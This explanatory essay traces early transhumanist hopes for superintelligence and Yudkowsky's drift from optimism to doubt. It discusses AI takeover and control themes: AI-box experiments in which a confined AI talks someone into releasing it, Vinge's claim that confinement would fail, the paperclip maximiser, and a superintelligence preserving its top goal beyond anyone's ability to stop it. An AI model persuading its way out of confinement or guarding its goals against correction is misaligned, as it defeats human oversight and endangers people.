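# What superintelligence is expected to do for humanity, and the danger of hoping for too much

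## What is superintelligence, and who first placed their hopes in it?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since at least the 1960s. In the 1990s a few small communities, most of them connected by magazines and email lists, began to think they might live to see superintelligence. Many members expected it to end disease, poverty and ageing. Most members were transhumanists, who believed that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Their hopes later reached the people who run AI companies.

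### Superintelligence, intelligence explosion, singularity

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined it as an intellect that far surpasses even the cleverest people at almost everything, from science to dealing with others, and that also has more "general wisdom". A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify either. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom pointed out that they are not intellects and that they do many things worse than a single brain does. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Under his definition, a superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not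 be conscious.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, described the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage often leave out this condition. Good also believed that human survival depended on building the machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before 2000.

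His argument gives a reason to think that improvement would continue, but whether it would be explosive depends on how hard each step is. Suppose the first doubling of machine intelligence takes two years, and a designer twice as clever does the next in half the time. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so an endless series of them fits within four years. Now suppose each doubling is also twice as hard as the one before. Every doubling then takes two years. This growth is still fast but not explosive, and the computer industry has sustained growth like it for decades.

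Vernor Vinge named the expected turning point the singularity. He taught mathematics at San Diego State University and won Hugo Awards for science-fiction novels such as *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, on his website, he lists a short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the text that people cite, is a talk he gave at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In it he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He saw four ways such intelligence might arise. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the two together counted as superhuman. Biologists might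 also improve the human brain itself.

Before Vinge used the word "singularity", John von Neumann had spoken of technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", in a conversation recalled by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the idea, because once something smarter than people drives progress, people's models of what comes next stop working. He had met this problem in his own work. Science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate honestly, he wrote, felt "an opaque wall across the future", and the wall was getting closer.

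He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind would be like a human mind but run much faster, say a million times. A "strongly" superhuman mind would differ in more than speed. He suggested that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, might still produce no human insight. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind.

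Vinge's essay is an odd founding text for a hopeful movement. He did imagine a universe "filled with benevolent gods", in which people owned willing servants a thousand times more capable than themselves. But he thought that rules strict enough to make such servants safe would also make them less capable, so competition would favour the dangerous models. He listed the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result, and said it might not be the scariest.

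Within five years the word "singularity" had taken on too many meanings. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson tried to clarify what it meant. He invited 34 people to comment, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and for two weeks in September 1998 anyone could join the argument by email.

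Bostrom's comment was the most useful piece of tidying. Writers were using "singularity", he observed, for at least three distinct claims:

- *Verticality*: technological progress becomes extremely fast, so that its curve on a graph runs almost straight up.
- *Superintelligence*: someone creates minds that greatly outperform human ones.
- *Unpredictability*: people on this side of the event cannot know what the world on the other side will be like.

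Any of these claims can be true while another is false. If a superintelligence appeared and changed the world over fifty years, the second would be true without the first. Bostrom doubted the third and regretted that some people had made it part of the definition. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to steer towards a good version of it. Anyone who expects the singularity to end ageing is also predicting what happens after it, and so has to give up Vinge's claim of unpredictability at least that far.

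In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September 1998, Vinge reduced his idea to two claims. Superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than anything in the past. Neither claim mentioned speed, which was what Hanson himself objected to. He argued that engineers make the easiest improvements first, so the remaining work gets harder even as they become more intelligent. Computers had for decades made chip designers far more capable, yet chips had kept improving at about the same rate.

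The meaning of "singularity" has never quite settled. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a more recent philosophical critique, starts from a definition with three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will bring a break in human history. The quantity is the general intelligence of machines that improve themselves, which is Good's idea under the name Vinge used. The different uses of the word all refer to a turning point at which greater-than-human intelligence transforms the world.

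### Nanotechnology and uploading

Two other technologies appear throughout the early writing. One is molecular nanotechnology, the proposed ability to build objects atom by atom. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described microscopic machines, which he named assemblers, that would put atoms where their designers wanted them, so that a factory could turn coal into diamond or sand into computers. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought such assemblers impossible, and most of the research that governments later funded as "nanotechnology" had little to do with them.

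Uploading means copying a person's mind to a computer. Someone would scan the brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons, and simulate that network on a powerful computer. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the original person would survive uploading.

Neither technology requires superintelligence by definition. The early authors linked them to it with an argument that Bostrom gave in the 1998 debate. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, and nanotechnology would make it easy to build hardware more powerful than a brain, on which people could grow an AI or run uploads of outstanding thinkers at high speed. Whichever came first would fairly soon lead to the other. This was a guess about engineering, as Bostrom admitted about parts of it, but it explains why the expectations usually appeared together.

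### The communities

The Extropians came first. Max More, a philosophy student who had moved from Britain to California, and his friend T. O. Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988, naming it after a made-up opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Creed* (2000), by the AI developer Ben Goertzel, puts that first print run at 50 copies. An email list followed in 1991, a conference in 1994 and a website in 1996, and the magazine had several thousand subscribers by the time it moved online in 1997. Goertzel had exchanged ideas with a few Extropians but knew only one of them well, and he was both fond of the movement and appalled by it. By his account, most Extropians were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government, and their doctrine explicitly said that a socialist could not be an Extropian.

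The better-known people Goertzel connects with the movement are Minsky, Drexler, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Regulars on the list itself included Hanson, the computer scientist Anders Sandberg, the cryptographer Hal Finney and Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko, who designed recommendation software. They had in common Drexler's books, Vinge's essay and novels, and Moravec's books on robots as humanity's successors. Moravec's hopes did not obviously extend to people. When the writer Mark Dery asked him in 1993 what robots would mean for society, he replied that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

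More's interest was life extension. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the youngest Extropians, thought the others were working on the wrong problem. He wanted to write a "seed AI", a modest program that could rewrite its own code to make itself steadily smarter, and then let the result deal with ageing, nanotechnology and the rest. People who wanted to bring about greater-than-human intelligence called themselves Singularitarians. Yudkowsky told a correspondent in July 1999 that their whole thesis and hope was that "with enough intelligence you can stop being mortal and everything falls into place". He used "mortal" to mean both liable to die and living in a fog, only occasionally doing something that resembles reasoning.

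Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* tried to sketch a complete route. He wrote that the future it described was not speculation: "I intend to spend my life making it real." Discussion on his Singularitarian mailing list led to the Singularity Institute, founded in July 2000 to work on seed AI. His circle overlapped heavily with those of Drexler and Goertzel, whose endorsements appeared at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*, the Institute's book-length study of how to design a superintelligence that would be reliably good for people.

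Yudkowsky's other list, SL4, took its name from his scale of "future shock levels", which sorts people by how much technological change they can contemplate calmly. Level zero is present-day technology. Level four includes the singularity and superhuman minds, and the list was for people already at that level. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare the world for nanotechnology, recommended the scale to its readers in *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*. It suggested that you have found your level when the lower ones bore you and the higher ones look flaky. It also called the scale a tool of "memetic engineering" and advised that careful wording could move people up it.

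In an email of October 2000, Yudkowsky complained that people were misusing the levels. He had meant them to measure what no longer shocked a person, but nearly everyone used them to measure what fascinated a person. The complaint was minor, but the confusion was a real hazard for a forum like this one, where members were expected to take the largest ideas in their stride.

The people who posted on SL4 included Wei Dai, who wrote about decision theory, and Justin Corwin, who reported on "AI-box" experiments. In these experiments, one person played a confined AI and tried to talk another into letting it out. Vinge had argued in 1993 that confinement would fail in roughly this way.

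Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, partly to give transhumanism academic respectability and partly to shed the cultishness that critics saw in the earlier groups. It drew different people from those groups, and its members did not have to be libertarians. More than fifty people commented on drafts of its FAQ, and by 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than a hundred countries. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a later profile of Bostrom, describes the transhumanists he joined in the 1990s as "a fractious quasi-utopian movement". They did disagree about the singularity. Some thought it likely while others expected no sudden break, and as late as 2008 only a minority of transhumanists believed that a singularity would come by 2050.

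People could read Kurzweil without joining anything. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted decades of exponential improvement in computing and other technologies, projected the curves forward and predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. He was more optimistic than most people on the lists about what it would mean for the average person, and his was the first version of the idea that much of the public encountered.

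Excluding those readers, the recorded counts total several thousand people, many of whom must have belonged to more than one group. Few worked in AI. Minsky and Moravec were exceptions, and Vinge described a 1992 workshop at a supercomputer company where the participants generally agreed that a mind could exist in something other than a brain. But he noted that most of the controversy in the field was still about whether a machine could equal a person. Few academics went on to ask what would happen once one did. Good's paper had little influence among his colleagues, and for decades the discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops organised by the Singularity Institute. Researchers probably stayed away because the subject was speculative and two AI booms had already ended in disappointment.

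### Three questions

Chalmers, a leading philosopher, asks three questions in *The singularity* (2010). He asks whether there is good reason to expect an intelligence explosion, how people could raise the chances of a good outcome, and what place humans would have in the world afterwards. It helps to divide the hopes for superintelligence in a similar way, into whether it will come, whether it will be safe, and what it could deliver if it came and were safe. Safe here means that it does what is good for people and does not escape their control or destroy them.

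People confuse these questions. Good answered yes to the last one, but only on the condition that the answer to the second is also yes, and that condition is lost when people cut short his sentence about the "last invention", as they often do. Vinge was confident about the first question and gloomy about the second. Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they argue that superintelligence is far off and conclude that its promised benefits are fantasy. A machine that nobody can build for two hundred years might still cure every disease once built. And a machine that arrives next year and obeys every instruction might still be unable to do some of what the Extropians wanted, because even a machine clever enough to find a cure would need laboratories, patients and years to test it.

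## What did the early communities expect superintelligence to give humanity?

*Sites* (November 1996), an email from the seventeen-year-old Yudkowsky, announced two new web pages that he thought would interest "all humans on the planet Earth". One was "Staring into the Singularity", an essay about how incomprehensible a smarter-than-human mind would be and how futile it was to discuss life after the singularity. The essay's "Interim Meaning of Life" was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

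He did not mention disease, poverty or death. Two weeks later, Yudkowsky told a sceptical correspondent that the slogan came from his failure to work out the meaning of life. He had settled on the provisional goal of creating minds that could. The emails are a better guide than the essay to what he thought in 1996, because he later updated the essay and the earliest copy that one commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find dates from 2000.

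Before that, he had hoped for more familiar things. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message from 1998, he recalled earlier dreams of effective immortality that had "a shiny cyberspace finish" but were otherwise unimaginative. Then he read Vinge's remark that extrapolation breaks down at the singularity and decided how he would spend the rest of his life, but the familiar hopes soon returned.

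### From a slogan to a list

*The Singularitarian Principles* (2000, revised until April 2001) was Yudkowsky's attempt to describe what Singularitarians had in common. Under the principle of "Apotheosis", which means becoming a god, he hoped for an endless life in which every human being keeps growing in intelligence and strength of personality. He also wrote that about 150,000 people died every day, and that he was working to stop death, child abuse, illiteracy, injustice, old age, poverty, torture, tyranny and any other ugliness the reader cared to name. He believed he was on the way to solving "quite literally, all the problems of the world".

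The next paragraph begins: "It's not a promise. It can never be a promise." He wanted unhappy people to know that somebody was working on it, and he accepted that Apotheosis might be unattainable. He thought the most common failure would be superintelligences that had no particular reason to be fond of people and broke them up for their atoms. He also listed Apotheosis among the principles a Singularitarian could reject.

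Singularitarians differed widely in how much they hoped for. Yudkowsky described one who expected only much faster economic growth, enough to end poverty and hunger. He described another who expected machines to turn the whole planet into tiny computers and upload everyone into private paradises, and a third who expected every human to end up with a personal network of universes. He thought all of them should work on roughly the same things now, despite these differences. If he was right, people in the movement had little practical reason to find out which of these hopes was reasonable.

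Daniel Clemmensen made the largest claim, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick quoted in *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001), from his book about the singularity. Clemmensen predicts that people and computers, linked through the internet, will form an intelligence that improves itself. Soon afterwards "everything that can be known, will be known", and anything the laws of physics allow will be achievable. Broderick suggested that this might begin around 2006. For contrast, he described a 1996 US Air Force study in which more than 200 participants produced 3,300 pages on six possible versions of 2025. None included a singularity, and Broderick found even the most futuristic one timid.

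Bostrom, by then at Oxford, expressed these hopes most soberly in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a short academic paper mostly about what goals to give a superintelligence. He found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve "or at least help us solve". He wrote that with advanced nanotechnology it could eliminate disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering of all kinds. It could also give people indefinite lifespans, revive people who had been frozen after death, and help everyone live closer to their ideals. Apart from reviving the frozen, most of this was also on Yudkowsky's list, but Bostrom did not talk of godhood.

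### Five kinds of hope

Kurzweil, who gave the most detailed account, expected poverty to end because nearly everything would become cheap. In the questions and answers he published to accompany his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that by the 2020s table-top machines would make just about anything from inexpensive raw materials. Solar panels made with nanotechnology would need to capture only 0.03 per cent of the sunlight falling on the Earth to supply all the energy he expected people to use in 2030.

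Kurzweil also argued that the benefits would not go only to the rich, as some people feared. The price of information technology of a given power halves every year, he said, so a $1,000 device would cost about a dollar after ten years. The price of AIDS drugs had already fallen from tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year to about a hundred in poor countries. Once factories could build goods from information and cheap materials, he expected the price of everything else to fall in the same way, until everyone had "great wealth at their disposal".

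Bostrom reached a similar conclusion without forecasting prices. He thought that if the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee "a very long and very good life", so it mattered more that everybody got something than how people divided the benefits. But someone would have to choose to share them, and he warned that the builders might design a superintelligence to serve only themselves or whoever had paid for it. Poverty could then continue even though there was more than enough for everyone.

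The authors agreed most about health and lifespan. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could give people indefinite lives by reversing ageing with medical nanotechnology or by offering to upload them. Kurzweil predicted that biotechnology would overcome most major diseases and greatly slow ageing in the 2010s, and that in the 2020s robots the size of blood cells would travel through the body destroying germs, correcting errors in DNA and reversing ageing. In his 2006 magazine article *Reinventing humanity*, he wrote that illness "as we know it" would be eradicated.

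Kurzweil's wording on death varied. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that people would be able to live as long as they wanted, which he called "subtly different" from living forever. He was bolder in the questions and answers, where he listed death, disease and ageing among the problems people were "now in a position to overcome". The publisher's summary of the book made a similar claim, that nanotechnology would "turn even death into a soluble problem". Yudkowsky also had a personal interest in the matter, because all four of his grandparents were alive when he wrote the *Principles* and he wanted them to stay alive until Apotheosis.

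These writers also hoped for better minds, partly because a very long life might be dull. Kurzweil conceded that living for many hundreds of years with nothing else changed would lead to "a deep ennui". His remedy was to put billions of tiny robots in the capillaries of the brain, where they would connect it to computers and vastly extend its intelligence. He expected the artificial part of people's intelligence to predominate by the 2030s. He repeated the idea in a later book, quoted in The New Republic's *The Prophet*, in which he expects people to extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045".

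In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky asked whether a transhuman would need artificial danger to have any fun, and whether immortals would have to alter their own minds to avoid boredom, so that they could happily spend a thousand years carving table legs. He thought not, and offered at least one activity that he argued would stay fun in the ordinary sense. Bostrom listed "fine-grained control" of mood and motivation among the technologies a superintelligence could develop. Yudkowsky's table-leg example shows why someone might want to use that control carefully.

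Yudkowsky's oldest hope for superintelligence was that it would bring moral wisdom. In the *Principles* he wrote that he would get everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years, and he believed there was at least as much left to learn. He thought there must be at least one argument he had never encountered that was as deep as any he knew. He called this the ultimate reason he was a Singularitarian. He put ending death and poverty under a different principle.

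Bostrom's version was more practical. He argued that a superintelligence could answer ethical questions better than people can, so far as those questions have answers that can be found through reasoning and evidence. For example, a government that cannot decide how to weigh the interests of future generations against those of people alive now could ask the superintelligence to estimate what its members would conclude if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think. People could also use it to work out what they meant by a badly worded request.

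Finally, the early communities hoped that superintelligence would rescue people from other catastrophes, above all from nanotechnology. Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a very short, planetwide war. He argued that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. Vinge was more pessimistic about machines than most, but in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) he similarly called the singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon".

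Bostrom argued that superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology if it came first and went well. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it and then survive superintelligence. Suppose that each technology, faced without help, has a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity. The chance of surviving both is then 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9) if nanotechnology comes first and 90 per cent if superintelligence does, provided that it removes the other danger completely. The numbers are only an illustration, but the same reasoning led Bostrom to favour developing superintelligence soon, "with great care".

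Kurzweil expected a series of defences against dangerous technology. Good nanobots would protect people from bad ones, human-level AI would protect them from nanobots that copied themselves, and protection from a dangerous AI would require a more intelligent AI. In a question-and-answer passage he wrote himself, the interviewer objected that this sounded like the story in which the world rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on down. Kurzweil replied that the more intelligent civilisation prevails, and referred readers to a chapter of the book for his strategy on unfriendly AI.

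### Why they expected it

Nobody in these communities seems to have written the case out as a formal argument. The same reasoning recurs often enough, though, to reconstruct it as five premises:

1. Intelligence is what produces technology.
2. A superintelligence would have vastly more intelligence than people do.
3. It would quickly master nanotechnology.
4. The great human problems are technical at bottom.
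5. It would want to help.

The main evidence that intelligence produces technology was the human species. Kurzweil pointed out that the genetic difference between chimpanzees and people is only a few hundred thousand bytes of information, yet it was enough for people to invent technology. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be better at science than any human, and possibly better than all of humanity together, so its arrival would speed up progress in every other field. Every hope on the list depends on this premise. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that technology needs intelligence, but critics dispute whether more intelligence would be enough to advance it.

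The early communities had several reasons to expect vastly more intelligence. Kurzweil noted that signals in a computer travel at close to the speed of light, at least three million times faster than signals in the brain, which travel at about a hundred metres per second. Bostrom argued that once one artificial mind exists, the next costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it on. He also thought that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would be much easier than the step from the AI of 2003 to human-level AI, and might take days.

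Yudkowsky reasoned that a machine with human abilities would keep its machine abilities. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he imagined a combination of the chess champion Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, the computer that beat him. This player could wonder where to put a queen and, a fraction of a second later, have examined a million moves. A program with every human ability would therefore be well beyond human from its first day. Yudkowsky thought programming would benefit most, because the AI would perceive code as directly as people perceive shapes and could use the skill to improve itself.

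To convey the scale of the progress he expected, Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, for whom one year would be like a millennium. If they became a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress. That century comes entirely from the speed, since a million hours is about 114 years. Kurzweil was assuming that progress would grow in proportion to thinking time, which is doubtful for any research that has to wait for an experiment.

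A modestly superhuman machine, or a large number of fast ones, might be enough to greatly improve medicine. The hope for moral wisdom depends on the strongest form of the premise, since Yudkowsky was counting on arguments that no human had thought of. It also depends on an assumption that is not among the five, that ethical questions have answers a cleverer mind could discover. Bostrom stated this condition openly. By 2001, Yudkowsky acknowledged that there might be no "truly objective formulation of morality", in which case he would choose Apotheosis anyway.

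Most of the physical benefits depend on nanotechnology. Bostrom argued in 1998 that a superintelligence would develop it quickly, and he later presented the end of ageing and disease, uploading and the revival of frozen bodies as applications of it. If Smalley was right that Drexler's assemblers are impossible, these benefits could not be achieved in the way Bostrom described. A superintelligence might still cure diseases some other way. Kurzweil described a separate route through biotechnology, in which doctors would switch off harmful genes, add new ones and regrow tissues from a patient's own cells, though he thought the gains from improving human biology would be limited.

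Yudkowsky explained how a program might get from thinking to building. At first it could use only the computers it had been given. Once it was intelligent enough to improve circuit designs, help with nanotechnology or work out how proteins fold, it would gain what he called "rapid infrastructure", the means to build physical things quickly, including better hardware for itself.

Kurzweil does not quite fit this pattern. He expected the general exponential trend in technology to bring mature nanotechnology in the 2020s, two decades before the singularity, which he had dated to 2045. He described a world without pollution or poverty, where people lived far longer, and called it "just the precursor". Most of his promises about health and wealth therefore depended on the trend continuing, not on superintelligence. If he was wrong about the trend, they could fail even if somebody built a superintelligence.

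The premise with the least argument behind it was that the great problems are fundamentally technical. Kurzweil traced his belief in it to the Tom Swift Jr. books, which he began reading at eight. In each book, the young inventor gets into terrible trouble, retreats to his basement laboratory and thinks of a solution. Kurzweil remained convinced that people can find an idea to overcome any difficulty, including relationship problems and the great social and cultural challenges. He offered this as a basic philosophy and did not try to prove it.

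The premise is fairly plausible for ageing and disease, since they are physical processes in the body, and pollution is similar. Poverty depends partly on how much is produced and partly on who gets it, as Bostrom's warning about selfish builders implies. Tyranny, cruelty and child abuse, which were also on Yudkowsky's list, are the hard cases. He wrote that some technologies could crush human stupidity "like an eggshell", but he did not explain how a technology would stop one person from tormenting another. He may have expected better minds to be kinder, or a superintelligence to intervene, and life would be very different in each case.

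Early writers disagreed most about why a superintelligence would want to help. In 1996 Yudkowsky argued that any mind able to question all its goals would be ethical, a position he soon gave up. By 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he treated how to create a mind and whether it would benefit the world as separate problems, and thought its designers had to make it benevolent. Bostrom agreed. He argued that a superintelligence might have no goal except to make paperclips, and would then turn first the Earth and later parts of space into paperclip factories.

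Bostrom thought that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. If it cares about people, it can see that becoming indifferent to them would be bad for them, so it has a reason not to change. He pointed out that this argument works only for a mind with a single top goal, which humans, with their competing drives, often lack. He therefore recommended giving a superintelligence an explicit top goal. If he is right, the original design matters a great deal, because a superintelligence whose top goal is making paperclips has the same reason to keep that goal.

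Kurzweil mostly avoided the problem by denying that humans and machines would be separate parties. He expected people to merge with their machines, so the machines would be human even if they were not biological. For people who chose not to merge, the superhuman intelligences would act as "devoted servants", which would take only a trivial portion of their own intellectual power. He gave little reason for the intelligences to do this beyond reverence for their biological origins.

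A superintelligence might also do nothing for people, good or bad. *Singularity Analysis* lists reasons why superintelligences might leave humanity alone and gives each a rough probability. Yudkowsky gave a "moderate probability" to the idea that the universe is easy to escape from and unpleasant for such minds, so they would leave it at once, perhaps leaving a few artefacts behind. He gave the same rating to the idea that they would discover that all goals are worthless and stop. In either case, humanity would still have to solve problems such as curing cancer without their help.

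Some of these hopes depend less on the machine's goodwill than others. A machine with no concern for anyone might still design a drug if it reliably did what its owners asked. Rescue from catastrophe depends on goodwill much more. A superintelligence that could stop every nanotechnology war would have to be stronger than all the governments and terrorists who might start one, so nobody could stop it if it had other goals.

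### How sure they were

Yudkowsky wrote *Singularity Analysis*, subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses", partly to answer More, who was sure that people would build human-level AI but doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superhuman AI. Yudkowsky argued against him at length but repeatedly admitted that More "could be right". He conceded that human-level intelligence might be a natural bottleneck, since every human seems to have stopped at about the same place. He guessed that an AI stuck there would break through within ten years.

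Broderick rated claims by their "bogosity factor", a ten-point scale for how much wishful thinking and nonsense a claim contains. Flat-Earth theory scored 10 and cold fusion about 9, while evolution and quantum theory scored zero. He gave a 5 both to nanotechnology in the near future and to the idea that science was on a rising curve towards superintelligence. He also quoted Drexler's 1988 warning that nanotechnology's wild-sounding ideas would suggest ideas that really were wild, and that its drama would attract flaky thinkers. Broderick placed the warning directly after Clemmensen's prediction that everything knowable would soon be known.

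Bostrom called his paper a "cartoonish sketch", and Vinge said in 2005 that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing". Even Kurzweil, the most confident of them, described the coming era as "neither utopian nor dystopian" and said it would make people more able to act on their destructive inclinations. He was especially worried about terrorists with engineered viruses, a danger he thought already existed, and had asked Congress for a crash programme to defend against them.

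Critics who say the early writers simply promised paradise overlook these hedges. But nearly all of the hedges concern whether superintelligence will come or whether it will be safe. The writers were far less cautious about what a safe superintelligence could do for people. Bostrom's "or at least help us solve" is one of the few qualifications on that point, and he did not say which problems he had in mind.

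He also warned that a superintelligence might faithfully create a world that people now think desirable, but that turns out to be a "false utopia" because it has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. He did not say what might be lost.

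## Why did some of the believers come to distrust their own hopes?

Some of the early believers ended up warning people about the superintelligence they had hoped for. Yudkowsky is the clearest case, because his emails from the 1990s survive and he later wrote a long series of essays about what he had got wrong. He took about six years to go from being sure that a superintelligence would be good to giving up his plan to build one as fast as possible. For most of that time, his doubts had no effect on the plan.

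### Why he thought a superintelligence would be good

In December 1996 a correspondent on the Extropian list accused Yudkowsky of worshipping the singularity. Yudkowsky had written that "the Powers", meaning superintelligences, would be ethical. He conceded that this sounded like faith, but replied that he based the claim on a theory of goals.

In Yudkowsky's theory, a mind acts to reach goals, and most goals serve other goals. Someone crosses the room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow their nose, and blows their nose to stop an itch. Checking this chain can save effort, because there is no reason to cross the room if a tissue is already within reach. A clever enough mind will check all its goals and find that most of them go back to something evolution or its upbringing gave it without justification. So it will look for a goal that justifies itself. Yudkowsky called this goal the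 Meaning of Life, compared it to the First Cause that is supposed to explain why anything exists, and concluded that it should be the same for everybody. A superintelligence that found it would follow it, and one that had not found it yet would keep looking, as he was doing. He therefore expected the Powers, meaning superintelligences, to be ethical, and wrote that "they won't knock us off".

The tissue example does not support this. It shows a mind checking one goal against a further goal, but a mind can't check its final goal that way because there is no further goal to check it against. Bostrom's paperclip machine could judge every factory it builds by whether the factory makes more paperclips. If it asked whether paperclips were worth making, it would still have only the number of paperclips to judge by.

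The argument has other gaps. Defining the Meaning of Life as a goal that justifies itself does not show that such a goal exists. If it does exist, a mind might understand it and not care. Yudkowsky partly recognized this, since he made the machine's ethics depend on whether the Meaning could override its built-in goals. The argument also doesn't connect the Meaning of Life with keeping people alive. If human lives had no objective meaning, he wrote, then ethically speaking he did not care "if we get ground up for spare atoms". He believed that they did have meaning, for reasons he had not published.

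Years later, a commenter on one of Yudkowsky's essays put the objection more briefly, imagining a cow that concludes superintelligence must imply "supermorality" just as the slaughterhouse bolt enters its brain. Yudkowsky grumbled that superficial analogies like this had helped his younger self dismiss the objection. Another reader then explained why this one was not superficial. The cow sees that its own intelligence helps it get what it wants, so it expects a much greater intelligence to help it even more, but the greater intelligence belongs to people, who want to eat the cow.

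By 1997 Yudkowsky had developed the argument into something he considered almost a proof, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning. If it has none, no outcome is better than any other, so all of them are worth zero. The expected value of an action is then:

*p* × (its value if life has a meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The argument was that if life has no meaning, every action has the same value, so that possibility cannot affect which action is best, and everyone should act as if life has a meaning. People had failed to find that meaning for 2,500 years, so the right thing to do was to build a superintelligence that could. Anyone who objected that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity was saying either that wiping out humanity was right or that nothing was right, and if nothing was right, building it could not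 be wrong.

The arithmetic is correct. As Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008, it works equally well if every outcome is worth 100, because the outcomes only need to be equal. The mistake is assuming that they would be equal if life had no meaning. "Life has no meaning" here amounts to saying that no argument could persuade every possible mind to want the same thing, and people could still strongly prefer some outcomes to others if that were true.

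Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a universal morality exists, in which case a superintelligence would find it and create a world worth 100. Otherwise the machine follows whatever goal it happens to have and kills everyone, which people would rate at −1,000. In the 1997 argument, the second case counts as zero, so the expected value is 50 and the machine should be built. If we also count what people want, the expected value is 50 − 500, or −450.

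### Doubts that left the plan alone

The first doubt was about nanotechnology. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled arguing in 1997 or 1998 with fellow enthusiasts who thought it would be easy to defend against nanotechnological weapons. Some of them talked about unassailable walls of diamond-like material. He answered that diamond would not withstand a nuclear weapon, and that people could not even secure computer networks, where they can observe every one and zero. By the end of the debate he had noticed, for the first time, that humanity might not survive.

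Yudkowsky even guessed that he had missed the danger of nanotechnology because he was too attached to the benefits. He then decided that people must build superintelligence at full speed, so as to have it before nanotechnology arrived, but he had already been planning to do that. The new reason was respectable, and Bostrom later reached a similar conclusion, but Yudkowsky had found it suspiciously quickly.

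He also tended to discount warnings, and had some evidence to justify it. At nine he had read *A Step Farther Out*, the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's answer to predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He grew up classing people who worried about technology with those who had once opposed smallpox vaccination, and in the 2008 essay he still thought this was mostly right. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs, and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. Such figures are a fair reason to be impatient with caution about medicines, but a poor guide to a technology that might kill everyone the first time it goes wrong.

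On 7 September 1998, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he admitted that his vision of the singularity had been "suspiciously malleable to my own desires". He had been sure that the Powers would be ethical, and had assumed this meant he would survive and become one of them. He still thought they would be ethical, but he no longer thought this would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms, since efficiency might require it. He said he could accept that the only reward for his work would be a painful death for himself, the people he loved and everyone else.

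He did not conclude that he should stop. He wrote that his dedication was "fairly unaffected" by whether the probabilities of these outcomes were 0 or 90 per cent. He reasoned that humanity was certain to die out within a billion years, and asked whether it would be so horrible if it died giving birth to something greater. He thought this attitude kept him honest because it let him look at any argument calmly, and people who can bear every answer do have less reason to fool themselves. But it also meant that no argument about the danger could change what he did.

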